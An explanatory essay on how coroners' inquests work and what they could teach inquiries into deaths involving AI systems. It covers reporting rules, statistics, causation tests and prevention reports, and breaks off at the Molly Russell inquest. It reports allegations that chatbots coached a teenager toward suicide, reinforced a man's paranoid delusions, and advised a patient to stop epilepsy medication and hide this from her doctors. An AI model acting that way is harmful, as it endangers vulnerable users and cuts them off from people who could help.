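# What coroners' inquests can teach inquiries into deaths involving AI systems

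## What is a coroner's inquest, and what would an AI version investigate?

A coroner is an independent official who investigates sudden, violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. An inquest is the public hearing at which a coroner, sometimes with a jury, establishes who died and when, where and how. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) traces the word "coroner" to a Norman-French term for "crown officer" and the formal post to twelfth-century England, during the reign of Richard I. Colonial governments carried the office abroad, and coroners still work in Canada, Australia and much of the United States.

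People have begun to die in circumstances that involve AI systems, and relatives and companies disagree about what part those systems played. An AI-linked death is one in which somebody alleges, or an official finds, that an AI system's output or action played a part, whether or not it was the cause. If a government wanted to set up an AI inquiry body to investigate such deaths, the inquest would be a natural model. A coroner can compel evidence, hears much of it in public, and can recommend changes to prevent other deaths. Whether the model suits a death that followed months of private conversation with a chatbot is less clear and depends on how inquests run in practice.

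### Which deaths reach a coroner, and which get a hearing

In England and Wales, the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* requires a coroner to investigate if they suspect that a death was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in custody or other state detention. Under *The Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019*, doctors must tell the coroner about any death they suspect was due to poisoning, a medicine or drug, violence, injury, self-harm, neglect, medical treatment or the person's work. They must also report any other death they think was unnatural and any whose cause they cannot determine. British Columbia's *Coroners Act* (2007) requires anyone, not only doctors, to immediately report a death they have reason to believe resulted from violence, accident, negligence or self-inflicted injury.

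Since September 2024, every death in England has gone either to a coroner or to a medical examiner, a doctor who checks the stated cause and decides whether to report the death to a coroner. In the United States, a medical examiner is instead a physician who does the coroner's job. In the first full year of the new English arrangement, deaths reported to coroners fell by 15 per cent to 147,814, about a quarter of all registered deaths, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026).

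Many of these cases end without an inquest, because a coroner who becomes satisfied about the cause of death before one begins, and sees no need to go on, must drop the investigation. The Act requires an inquest if the coroner still suspects a violent or unnatural death, or if the person died in detention. Coroners opened 35,989 inquests in 2025. Few of the 39,118 that ended that year resembled a trial. Coroners completed 6,448 entirely on paper, which they may do only if no interested person reasonably asks for a hearing and a hearing would serve no public interest. An interested person is a family member, company or other party with a legal right to see the evidence and question witnesses. In another 18,048, the coroner held a hearing but accepted written evidence in place of live testimony.

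Juries are rarer still and sat in 527 inquests in 2025, about 1 per cent. The coroner must summon one when a person dies in detention from violent, unnatural or unknown causes, when a police officer's act or omission led to the death, or when the death came from a "notifiable" accident, poisoning or disease. A jury has seven to eleven members, who must all agree unless, after long enough deliberation, only one or two dissent.

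An inquest must have a jury if the death resulted from a notifiable accident, meaning one that any Act requires someone to report to a government department or inspector. The jury is compulsory whether or not anybody made the report, according to the Chief Coroner's *Jury inquests*, guidance from the judge who leads the coroner system. So if Parliament required companies to notify a department of fatal accidents involving AI systems, inquests into those deaths would need juries. Suicides, the deaths that have caused most public alarm about chatbots, would probably still have no guaranteed jury. The workplace reporting regulations that apply to railways do not count a suicide as an accident, and a statute on AI incidents might well copy them.

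### Finding facts without finding fault

An English coroner or jury must determine who the dead person was, and how, when and where they came by their death. Where human rights law requires it, "how" also covers the surrounding circumstances. The Act forbids them from giving an opinion on anything else, or reaching a conclusion that appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. They can still conclude that the person was "killed unlawfully", as long as they don't name who was responsible. The British Columbia Coroners Service describes the aim of an inquest as "fact-finding, not fault-finding", and the rule there is stricter. Juries may not make any finding of legal responsibility or reach any conclusion of law.

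An inquest's procedure follows from its aim, so there is no prosecutor or claimant. The coroner decides which witnesses to call and questions them first. Lawyers for the interested persons go next, ending with the witness's own lawyer, and then jurors may ask questions. Nobody may make a closing speech about the facts. The coroner sums up the evidence and explains the law, including the legal test for cause, before the jury deliberates. Lawyers for a company or the family can therefore test a damaging witness's testimony but cannot end the hearing by telling jurors what to make of it.

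An inquest can be harsh even though it doesn't decide guilt or liability. The Coroners Court of Victoria's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) describes one into the death of a 42-year-old pilot whose light aeroplane crashed in September 2022. The coroner concluded that he had lost control after flying into cloud and becoming disoriented, then investigated how he had come to be licensed. Recreational Aviation Australia, the organisation that oversees such pilots, had improperly issued his certificate. The coroner found that it had also pursued a "deliberate strategy to hide key issues" from the court, referred its conduct to the state's chief prosecutor, and ordered it to pay a third of the legal expenses of the pilot's next of kin. An inquest into a death involving an AI system could be just as harsh on the company that made it.

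### Four versions of the same office

The systems that grew out of the English office differ most over when a death earns a public hearing.

| | Who investigates | When an inquest is compulsory | Who makes the findings | Inquests in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | A coroner, who is a judge | Suspected violent or unnatural deaths; deaths in state detention | Usually the coroner; a jury of 7 to 11 in about 1% | 35,989 opened (2025) |
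| British Columbia | A coroner, under a chief coroner | Deaths in police custody, with exceptions | Always a jury, of 5 to 7 | 14 listed (2024) |
| Victoria | A coroner in a specialist court | Deaths in custody or care that were not natural; homicides with nobody charged | The coroner | 58 finalised (2024–25) |
| United States | An elected or appointed coroner, a medical examiner or, in places, the sheriff | Varies by state; often only deaths in jail or at police hands | Varies; a coroner's jury in Montana | Rare |

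Differences in the rules explain most of the gap between the first row and the next two, and population explains little. In England and Wales an inquest is the default for an unnatural death. Victoria's coroners, who must be magistrates or lawyers with at least five years in practice, gather statements and hold preliminary hearings to avoid the need for a full inquest, chiefly to shorten the process for families. They finalised 7,290 investigations in 2024–25 and held an inquest in 0.8 per cent of them. In British Columbia the chief coroner may direct an inquest where the public has an interest in learning what happened, or where a dangerous practice caused the death and recommendations could prevent further deaths. This discretion led to few inquests in 2024, when 12 of the 14 on the province's list concerned the police.

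The United States has a more mixed system, with both medical examiners and coroners. According to the National Academies, medical examiners covered all of 22 states and Washington, DC, in 2023, while 11 states had coroners in every county and 14 more had them in some. A medical examiner is a doctor, usually trained in forensic pathology, whom a government appoints to determine the cause of death and its "manner", a category such as accident, suicide or homicide. Coroners are often elected, and *Coroner and Medical Examiner Laws*, a survey by the CDC, the US public health agency, reports that most states do not require them to be physicians. Common requirements are being a registered voter, meeting a minimum age, having no felony convictions and completing a training course. California law lets the sheriff serve as coroner in 48 of the state's 58 counties.

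These offices mainly produce death certificates, and public inquests survive in only a few places. According to Missoula County's *Coroners Inquests*, Montana still requires one for most deaths in jail and for deaths in police custody or caused by an officer who has not been charged. A Wyoming coroner who still holds them for police shootings told WyoFile that they have become less common and that some officials consider them "antiquated". The scarcity of American inquests matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the largest chatbot companies are American and so are many of the families suing them.

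### The deaths an AI inquiry body would face

Four kinds of AI-linked death have already occurred, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied this in its response to the court. Both sides accept that he used ChatGPT, but they dispute what part, if any, it played in his death. An inquest would have to examine that question.

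A user may also follow medical advice from an AI system. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports a claim by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. They allege that GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, produced a plan for stopping the drug and advised her not to tell her doctors. The headline states the lawsuit's allegation as fact, an error that an inquiry body would have to correct repeatedly.

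In other cases the person who dies never used the chatbot. The shootings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have led to an inquest. OpenAI acknowledged after the shootings that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the attack. The ban shows that the attacker had used ChatGPT, but not that the chatbot contributed to the killings or that a warning to the police would have prevented them.

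The remaining kind is crashes under automated driving. The OECD's *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* records two in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, struck stationary vehicles. BlueCruise only partially automates driving, so a human driver was still responsible for watching the road. The entry states that the system's failure to brake or steer "directly led" to the deaths, but software generated that text, and the OECD warns that its incident monitor should not be taken as its official view. The entry is no substitute for a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crashes.

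English law already requires doctors to report most of these deaths to a coroner, because self-harm, violence and injury are all reportable whether or not anyone notices the AI system's role. The most likely gap is deaths that follow medical advice. If a person with epilepsy stops treatment on an AI system's advice and dies in a seizure, a doctor may reasonably see a natural death from a known disease and not report it. Elsewhere, the gap comes later, when an official decides whether to hold a hearing. A suicide after heavy chatbot use would automatically lead to an inquest in England, but in Victoria or British Columbia an official would have to choose to hold one. Most American families would receive only a death certificate, and any public account would have to come from a lawsuit.

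An inquest's focus on one death is a further difficulty, because the same chatbot talks to millions of people. In King County, Washington, inquests into deaths involving police officers generally keep an officer's disciplinary history from the jury, on the ground that it does not help explain the particular incident. The same reasoning would exclude a model's record with other users, which may be the best evidence of a dangerous pattern. British Columbia's statute allows the chief coroner to order a single inquest into several deaths with similar facts, and to appoint a death review panel to study a group of deaths and recommend ways of preventing more. An AI inquiry body would need something like both of these powers to investigate patterns across users.

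Two other kinds of institution might investigate these deaths instead of a coroner. A public inquiry is a one-off investigation that a government sets up, with its own terms of reference, into a matter of public concern. An accident investigation board, such as the NTSB, is a permanent technical body that investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign liability. As of 6 December 2026, no country appears to have created a dedicated body for AI-linked deaths. Coroners and medical examiners handle them like any other death, and the NTSB can investigate a car crash, but no accident investigation board is dedicated to chatbots. The OECD's monitor collects and labels news reports of AI incidents but does not examine witnesses or company records.

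## How would anyone know that an AI system was involved in a death?

Usually people would know only if somebody had read the dead person's conversations with the system. The rules on reporting a death to a coroner don't require anyone to report what software the person had been using, so an inquest into a suicide may end without anyone mentioning a chatbot.

### What the duty to report covers

In England and Wales, the main duty to report deaths to a coroner falls on doctors. According to the Chief Coroner's guidance on death referrals, no regulations governed doctors' reports until *The Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* took effect in October 2019. Most of the grounds for reporting concern what happened to the person, and others cover gaps in what officials know, such as an unidentified body. No ground mentions software, and the only one that names products covers deaths that a doctor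 suspects were due to a medicine, a controlled drug or a psychoactive substance.

The Ministry of Justice's *Revised guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations* defines "due to" as a contribution that is more than minimal. A doctor who suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a suicide would have no separate ground to use and would report self-harm. The notice would not prompt them to mention the chatbot. It must give the person's name, date of birth, sex, address and occupation, the next of kin, the place and time of death, any consultant who attended the person in the fortnight before death and, for a child, a parent's details. The doctor must also add anything else they know and consider relevant, which could include the chatbot, but few doctors will know what was on a patient's phone.

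Draft guidance on the regulations, with comments by the Royal College of Pathologists, says that a friend, a relative or the police may also report a death to the coroner, and that registrars must do so in certain circumstances. In British Columbia everyone has a duty to report, but the grounds there also concern how the person died. Victoria's coroners receive reports of deaths that appear unexpected, unnatural or violent, or that follow an accident or injury. A parent who had found alarming chats could pass them on in any of these places, but none of the reporting rules requires an official to ask for them.

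When a death in England looks natural, the medical examiner may be the only official who could find out that an AI system was involved. NHS England's *National Medical Examiner's report for 2025* counts 501,427 deaths that medical examiners scrutinised, and describes how they let bereaved people raise concerns with somebody who had no part in the person's care. Deaths referred to coroners fell by 24.2 per cent between 2023 and 2025, which NHS England presents as a success because many of the lost referrals were unnecessary. With fewer referrals, more depends on the examiner's conversation with the family. A question about medical advice from a chatbot would be easy to add to that conversation, and might reveal that the person had stopped taking a prescribed drug because an AI system recommended stopping.

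### What coroners' records leave out

As of December 2026, no coroner service appears to record the use of a chatbot or other AI system as a separate item of data. The categories in *Coroners statistics 2025* include suicide, misadventure, road traffic collision and industrial disease, but none for software. A coroner who wanted to describe a chatbot's part in a death would probably do so in a narrative conclusion, a finding written in sentences. The statisticians put narrative conclusions under "unclassified", along with several other kinds of outcome. That group held 11,686 conclusions in 2025, or 30 per cent of the total, and the published figures do not break it down.

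The Ministry can add a category when a cause of death seems important enough. The current drugs and alcohol category dates from 2014 and accounted for 4,659 conclusions in 2025. Drug deaths are easier to count than deaths involving chatbots because laboratories test for drugs. Coroners ordered post-mortem examinations with toxicology in 23,063 cases in 2025, and a positive test puts the drug on the record even if the family knew nothing about it. No routine test shows that a person had been confiding in a chatbot. A new category would record few deaths unless somebody also routinely examined phones and accounts.

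Health services can also miss a chatbot's involvement. In September 2025 someone used freedom of information law to ask Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) how many patients had attempted suicide after inappropriate advice from a chatbot. The trust replied that the question was "not applicable" because it had no chatbots in use. But patients can use commercial chatbots at home without telling the trust.

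### How cases come to light now

In practice the public learns about these deaths from relatives, lawyers and journalists. Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his phone after his death, and they made them public by suing OpenAI. His father then told US senators that the chatbot had turned from a homework helper into a confidant and finally "a suicide coach", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI has said the original complaint included "selective portions of his chats" that need more context. An inquest could ask for the whole record, not just the passages the family's lawyers chose for the complaint.

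Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists two other cases that became public within weeks of that lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal reported that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. The mother of a 29-year-old woman wrote in The New York Times about the conversations her daughter had with ChatGPT before dying by suicide. The woman's parents had discovered those conversations five months after she died, when an English inquest might already have finished.

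Inquests sometimes hear evidence that a person used an AI system before dying. In March 2026 a coroner's court in Winchester heard that a 16-year-old boy from Hampshire had consulted ChatGPT about suicide in the hours before he died, according to The Guardian (2026). Police who examine a phone to establish a person's state of mind may come across a chatbot app, but they may also stop looking once they find a note or message that settles the person's intention. English coroners need to be satisfied about intention to reach a conclusion of suicide, and they can often establish it without reading the chats.

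By any of these routes, a case is more likely to become known if the person left their phone unlocked, had not deleted their conversations, and had relatives with the time and confidence to search them and then approach a lawyer. People who lived alone, or whose families preferred privacy, are likely to be missing from the public count.

### What databases built on news reports can count

Researchers have tried to collect AI-linked harms in public databases, which mostly draw on the same news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the largest study of these databases' limits, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection inspired by aviation safety databases. Aviation has specialist investigators who establish what went wrong before anyone files the result, but the AI database has none. Its editors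 accept an incident if someone can plausibly argue that harm occurred, so its entries on deaths can rely on second-hand accounts. For example, one text it holds on Adam Raine is a commentary on his family's legal complaint, so the text repeats allegations that OpenAI denies.

The database's operators have tried to fill the gap by asking developers to explain what happened, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have drawn a response since this began in 2023. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, and they warn that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. They think it is still useful for studying how companies, legislators and the public react to harm. More technical detail is available about the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, because official investigators published their findings. A researcher later identified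 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports.

The database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also depends on the media, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. So does the evidence on mental health. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review from March 2026, searched mainly through Google News for cases in which a person's mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. It found 71 articles describing 36 separate cases, most of them known only from journalism.

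These collections cannot supply a death rate, or even show reliably whether deaths are rising. Counting the articles in that review would give twice the number of cases. Publicity also bunches cases together. The Tech Justice Law Project, an American legal group, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on one day and told reporters it did so to show the variety of people affected, according to Biometric Update. A database that dated cases by publication would show a jump on the day the lawyers chose. Some of the seven cases concerned people who were still alive, so even a careful count of incidents would not be a count of deaths.

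Other industries get closer to a full count by collecting reports from several groups. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how American aviation records collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that 91 per cent of these collisions reached the regulator, through one main reporting system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of the reports, but they also added details to another 7 per cent that somebody else had filed. The equivalent for AI-linked deaths would be to collect reports from coroners, doctors, families and companies, with a shared way of recognising when two reports concern the same person.

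### How few deaths lead to a warning

Even when a coroner knows what contributed to a death, the public may never see a warning about it. In England and Wales, coroners give these warnings in prevention of future deaths reports (PFD reports), which they send to bodies that could reduce a risk of death. The recipient must reply within 56 days. Coroners issued 654 PFD reports in 2025, equal to 2 per cent of the inquests that ended that year, and three coroner areas issued none.

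Opioid deaths give the best measure of how selective these reports are, because toxicology identifies the drug and national statisticians count the deaths. Dernie, France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, collected all 3,897 PFD reports on the judiciary's website from July 2013 to February 2022. Four reviewers screened the reports independently, using a definition of opioid fixed in advance, and found 219 deaths that an opioid had caused or contributed to. In the median year, 1.2 per cent of officially counted opioid deaths led to a PFD report (interquartile range 0.84 to 1.29 per cent).

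The figure is low partly by design, since a coroner should write a report only if they think somebody ought to act. But Dernie and colleagues also found signs that the decision to write one depends on the coroner. In the South-West of England, opioids accounted for 18.5 per cent of all PFD reports, against 5.6 per cent nationally. Nobody audits whether coroners write reports when they should. If coroners treated AI-linked deaths in the same way, a hundred such deaths would lead to about one public warning. The true rate could be higher for a new hazard with an obvious company to write to. Either way, the number of PFD reports that mention chatbots is a poor guide to how many deaths involved them.

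### Pooling single cases

A coroner may see only one AI-linked death in a career, so finding a pattern requires comparing many files. Australia and New Zealand have the most developed system for this, the National Coronial Information System. It holds coded data on deaths reported to coroners in both countries, along with documents such as the police account, the autopsy report and the coroner's finding. Approved researchers can search those documents for a new hazard before a code for it exists, provided that a police officer, pathologist or coroner recorded it.

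England and Wales have nothing as complete. The judiciary publishes PFD reports on a website, and Georgia Richards, a researcher at Oxford, built the Preventable Deaths Tracker to make them searchable. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, the Oxford group behind the tracker, says it aims to warn people about recurring hazards. The labels on the official site are of limited use for that. Richards and her colleagues found that one in five reports on suicides carried the suicide label, according to slides from Government Events (2026). In the opioid study, 37 per cent of the reports were under the heading for alcohol, drugs and medication, and 4 per cent were under "product related deaths".

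The website that publishes coroners' reports already has a heading for products, but reports seldom appear under it even when a product was involved. Reports about online services are also hard to find by category. In October 2025 a coroner in South London sent Google a report about the death of a child, Leo Barber (Gritt, 2025). The website labels the report by kind of death, including child death and suicide, and none of the report's labels names an online service. Someone looking for warnings to technology companies would have to search by recipient.

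Language models can now search the text of the reports without relying on the labels. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read 4,730 reports to identify suicides by people aged 18 or under. The Office for National Statistics had searched by hand, starting from the website's labels, and found 37. The model found 73 in under five and a half minutes, including 11 from before the period the statisticians covered. Three psychiatrists then read those 73 reports mixed with 73 others, without knowing which the model had chosen. The model agreed with their final judgement on 97 per cent of the reports. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93.

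This is strong evidence that the reports the model picked out were the right ones, but much weaker evidence that it found them all. The comparison reports were a random 73 of the 4,657 the model rejected. If 1 per cent of those rejections were wrong, the model would have missed about 47 child suicides, and the sample would probably contain one or none of them. The 36 extra reports the model found within and before the official period are still a large gain, and the same method could be used now to search the reports for chatbots.

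A search of PFD reports could find only what coroners had written. Coroners do not have to give the person's age in these reports, and 37 per cent of the opioid reports left it out. If age is often missing, an app that nobody asked about will be missing too. The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its National Violent Death Reporting System relies on staff who read death investigation records and fill in set variables from a codebook. Ranjit, Cho and colleagues tested language models as assistants for that work in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, and report that the models matched the existing entries about 85 per cent of the time across 50 variables. Models like these could fill in a new variable for chatbot use in past cases, but only from records in which an investigator had noted it.

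### What the company can see

The provider stores the conversations that the coroner lacks, and software can scan them for signs of danger. Until recently OpenAI did little scanning for suicide risk. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with millions of messages. OpenAI says that spotting a risk that becomes clear only over many messages is a difficult, long-term challenge.

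Even a company that sees a warning sign may not learn of a death, because a user who dies stops typing, as does one who cancels a subscription. Deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can start to run only once a company knows that something has happened. Companies also do not always pass on the warning signs they see. In September 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It later introduced alerts for parents of teenage users, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported a finding that these had not worked as intended.

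In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this implied roughly 1.2 million people a week. The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

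Neither figure shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. The company counted conversations, so its estimate does not show how many of these people attempted suicide or died. Many may have been suicidal before they opened the app and turned to it because they had nobody else to tell. ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The figures also include no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them whatever it does.

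Finding chatbot conversations on the phone of someone who died by suicide does not show that the chatbot contributed to the death. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, which is about 940 a week. If a third of Americans used a chatbot in any given week, users were otherwise like everybody else, and chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 300 of the people who died each week would still have been users. To learn whether chatbots had an effect, somebody would have to match accounts to death records and compare the users who died with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Coroners hold the death records and the companies hold the accounts, and there is no routine arrangement for matching them.

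## How does an inquest decide what caused a death?

At an inquest, the coroner or jury decides whether something probably contributed to one person's death, using evidence about that person. They don't have to match user accounts to death records or compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. The conclusions they could reach about a chatbot depend on two legal tests and on how broadly the coroner interprets the word "how".

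### From the evidence to the record

An English inquest ends with a five-part form called the Record of Inquest. In order, the parts give the person's name; the medical cause of death; how, when and where they died; the conclusion; and the details a registrar needs to register the death. The Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, a chapter of the guidance that coroners use in court, explains how to fill in the form. The guidance does not bind coroners, according to No5 Barristers' Chambers' *The 2025 Chief Coroner's Bench Guidance* (2025), but it takes precedence over the Chief Coroner's older notes where they conflict.

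The medical cause is the disease or injury that a doctor would put on a certificate. A pathologist often proposes it, but the coroner or jury decides, and can reject the proposal if the evidence as a whole points to a different cause. The Chief Coroner warns that some doctors list every illness the person had, whether or not it mattered, and tells coroners to keep only conditions known or suspected to have contributed to the death. A chatbot could not appear in this part of the form because it is not a medical condition.

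Anything about a chatbot would have to go under "how". In an ordinary inquest, "how" means "by what means", as the Court of Appeal settled in Jamieson in the 1990s. This can include more than the medical cause. For a plumber who died of an asbestos disease, the answer is that his work exposed him to the fibres.

Coroners should first make findings of fact, usually giving reasons where the evidence conflicts. They then use those facts to write a short account of how the person died, and finally choose a conclusion, which has to follow from the rest. The form lists nine suggested short conclusions, including accident, suicide and natural causes, and the Chief Coroner prefers these where possible because they are clear and easy to count. Coroners can instead give a narrative conclusion, which should still be brief.

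A short conclusion can leave out much of what happened. The Chief Coroner gives the example of an unknown driver who speeds down a badly lit street, hits parked cars, kills a pedestrian and drives off. The third part of the form would describe all of this, but the conclusion would be "accident" or "road traffic collision". The public often takes "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame, which the Chief Coroner calls a significant misunderstanding. Researchers who count conclusions would learn nothing about what that driver did, or about any part a chatbot played in deaths recorded as suicide.

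### When "how" includes the circumstances

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and obliges the state to investigate when its agents may have been involved in a death that breached that right. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in the Middleton case that an inquest serving as this investigation must establish "by what means and in what circumstances" the person died. The court said such an inquest could conclude, for example, that someone died by suicide partly because nobody had recognised the risk or taken suitable precautions. An ordinary inquest should describe the facts in neutral terms, whereas an Article 2 inquest may criticise what people did.

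These wider inquests mostly concern people in the state's care, such as prisoners. If somebody died at home after months of conversation with a private company's chatbot, the death would not normally qualify, because no agent of the state was involved. It might qualify if a public health service had supplied the chatbot.

In an ordinary inquest, the coroner does not have to find out why somebody took their own life. The High Court case *Toogood v Coroner of Somerset* (2026) concerned a 72-year-old farmer whose daughter disputed a conclusion of suicide. The coroner told the court that her duty was to answer the four questions, which do not include "why". The judge dismissed the daughter's claim and repeated a long-standing rule that the coroner decides how far an inquest should go, and that higher courts interfere only if the decision is irrational or otherwise unlawful.

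A coroner's discretion over the scope of an inquest matters a great deal for AI-linked deaths, because a chatbot's influence on a suicide mostly concerns why the person did it. One coroner could lawfully establish the means and the intention without reading the conversations, while another could spend two weeks on the same person's online life. Families have little power to make a coroner widen a narrow inquest.

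### How sure, and how much

The first of the two tests is how certain a coroner or jury must be. They decide every fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the fact is more likely than not to be true. Until recently suicide was an exception and needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial.

The exception ended with the case of James Maughan, who died in Bullingdon prison in 2016. The coroner thought a jury could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Maughan had meant to die, so he withheld the short conclusion of suicide. He let the jurors write a narrative about what had probably happened, and they wrote that Maughan had probably intended to kill himself. Maughan's brother argued that they should have applied the criminal standard to the narrative too.

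In *R (Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020), the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument by three to two and applied the balance of probabilities to all short conclusions, including suicide and unlawful killing. Lady Arden reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal proceeding, that using two standards for the same question makes no sense, and that the criminal standard probably led coroners to under-record suicide. Lord Kerr, dissenting with Lord Reed, saw nothing wrong with treating suicide and unlawful killing as special. He also thought a note on the official form had given the criminal standard the force of law, so that only Parliament could remove it.

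A conclusion of suicide requires findings that the person died by their own deliberate act and that they intended to die. Since Maughan, a coroner need not rule out every other explanation. In Toogood, the judge accepted that the coroner could infer intention from the circumstances, but said she could not presume suicide or fill gaps in the evidence with speculation.

The second test concerns the size of the contribution. In *Tainton v Preston and West Lancashire Coroner* (2016), the High Court combined the two tests into one question, which is whether, on the balance of probabilities, the conduct "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially contributed to death". The court warned against confusing the two tests. A cause can be quite small, and can be one of several, but the coroner must think it more likely than not that it contributed to the death.

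The contribution must also be real. Judges have held that it is not enough for something to have made the death more probable or taken away a better chance of survival. Tainton shows how hard this test can be to meet. James O'Neill, a prisoner, died of cancer of the oesophagus in October 2013, after prison health staff had failed to refer him to a doctor. The NHS trust that employed them admitted that he should have been diagnosed about five months earlier. To find that the delay shortened his life, a jury would have had to assume that the cancer had not already spread too far, that he would have accepted chemotherapy, and that he could have tolerated it. His consultant first met him in July 2013 and could not say what his condition had been that February. The coroner refused to let the jury decide whether the delay had shortened his life, and the High Court agreed.

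Coroners decide whether to refuse a possible finding by asking whether there is evidence on which a properly directed jury could reach it, and whether it would be safe to do so. A coroner sitting without a jury must ask both questions too. The second gives some protection to people whom a finding might damage, since they have fewer rights at an inquest than at a trial. UK Human Rights Blog's *Coronial Causation* (2019) quotes a judge who described this second question as a "wider and more subjective filter". But in 2023 the High Court held that coroners cannot call a conclusion unsafe merely because they would disagree with it.

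### Causes that nobody can prove

Statistics alone rarely settle what caused a death. Hill Dickinson's *Medical causation* explains that, since the High Court's 2019 decision in Chidlow, a coroner needs more than figures showing that most patients in the same position survive. Parklane Plowden's *R (Carole Smith) v HM Assistant Coroner for North West Wales* records that the coroner in a later case reminded herself of this point. If a study one day showed that heavy use of a particular chatbot more than doubled the risk of suicide, it would suggest that most suicides among the chatbot's heavy users would not have happened without it. A coroner would still want evidence that the death being investigated was one of them.

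Not all inquests treat a possible but unproved cause the same way. In an Article 2 inquest, the coroner may record such a cause, or let the jury record it, if it is more than speculation, but has no duty to do so. The judges in Tainton nevertheless held that the record of O'Neill's inquest should have mentioned the admitted failings and stated that nobody could conclude that they had significantly shortened his life. They said that a finding of natural causes that left out the failings "verged on misleading by omission".

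UK Inquest Law Blog's *Possible causation and Art 2 conclusions* describes this as a side-step around the earlier rule that coroners have a choice. The result is awkward because a public body that admits a failing can expect it to be recorded even without proof that it contributed to the death, while a body that denies the same failing may keep it out of the record.

In an ordinary inquest, the kind most chatbot users' families would get, the coroner records what probably contributed to the death. Other facts belong in the record only if it would be deficient without them. If the evidence showed only that a chatbot might have contributed, the coroner would normally leave its role out of the conclusion, even if the court had examined it at length.

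The coroner could still send a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report. These reports are triggered by a concern about future deaths, according to the slides in Government Events' *What can be learnt from coroners' inquests*. The concern can arise from anything the investigation reveals, so a coroner could warn a chatbot company about a danger without finding that the danger had contributed to the death under investigation.

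### Criticism without liability

The Act bans conclusions that appear to determine liability, and the Chief Coroner stresses the word "determine". Findings of fact may be as blunt as the evidence allows, and in an Article 2 inquest they can include words such as "inadequate" and "serious failure". Coroners should avoid "negligence", "carelessness" and "breach of duty", which are terms used in civil claims.

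Ordinary inquests also allow some criticism. In January 2020 a ball struck a spectator on the head as players warmed up for a youth rugby match in Somerset. She had aplastic anaemia, a blood disorder that made the injury far more dangerous, and she later died. The coroner's conclusion was "Accidental death contributed to by poor supervision and spectator safety management." Two rugby clubs challenged the conclusion, arguing that "poor" implied a failure to meet a legal standard. UK Inquest Law Blog's *"Poor" but Not Negligent* reports that two High Court judges in turn refused to let the challenge go ahead, the second in April 2026. They held that people can do something poorly without being negligent.

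An English coroner could probably write that a user took his own life, that a chatbot's replies contributed to his decision, and that its safeguards for suicidal users were poor. The coroner could not write that the company was negligent in releasing the chatbot. Naming the company would probably be lawful, since the Chief Coroner accepts that a record may name an employer whose staff fell short, but coroners customarily leave such names out. "Neglect" would be harder to apply. In coroners' law it means a gross failure to provide basic care to someone who depends on others for it, such as a child or a prisoner, and few courts would see a software company as a carer.

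### The inquest into Molly Russell

The best-known English inquest into online influence is Molly Russell's. She was a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London who died in November 2017. The inquest ran from 20 to 30 September 2022, nearly five years later, according to SWGfL's *Molly Russell Inquest*. The law did not require the coroner, Andrew Walker, to examine what she had seen on social media, but he made it a central question.

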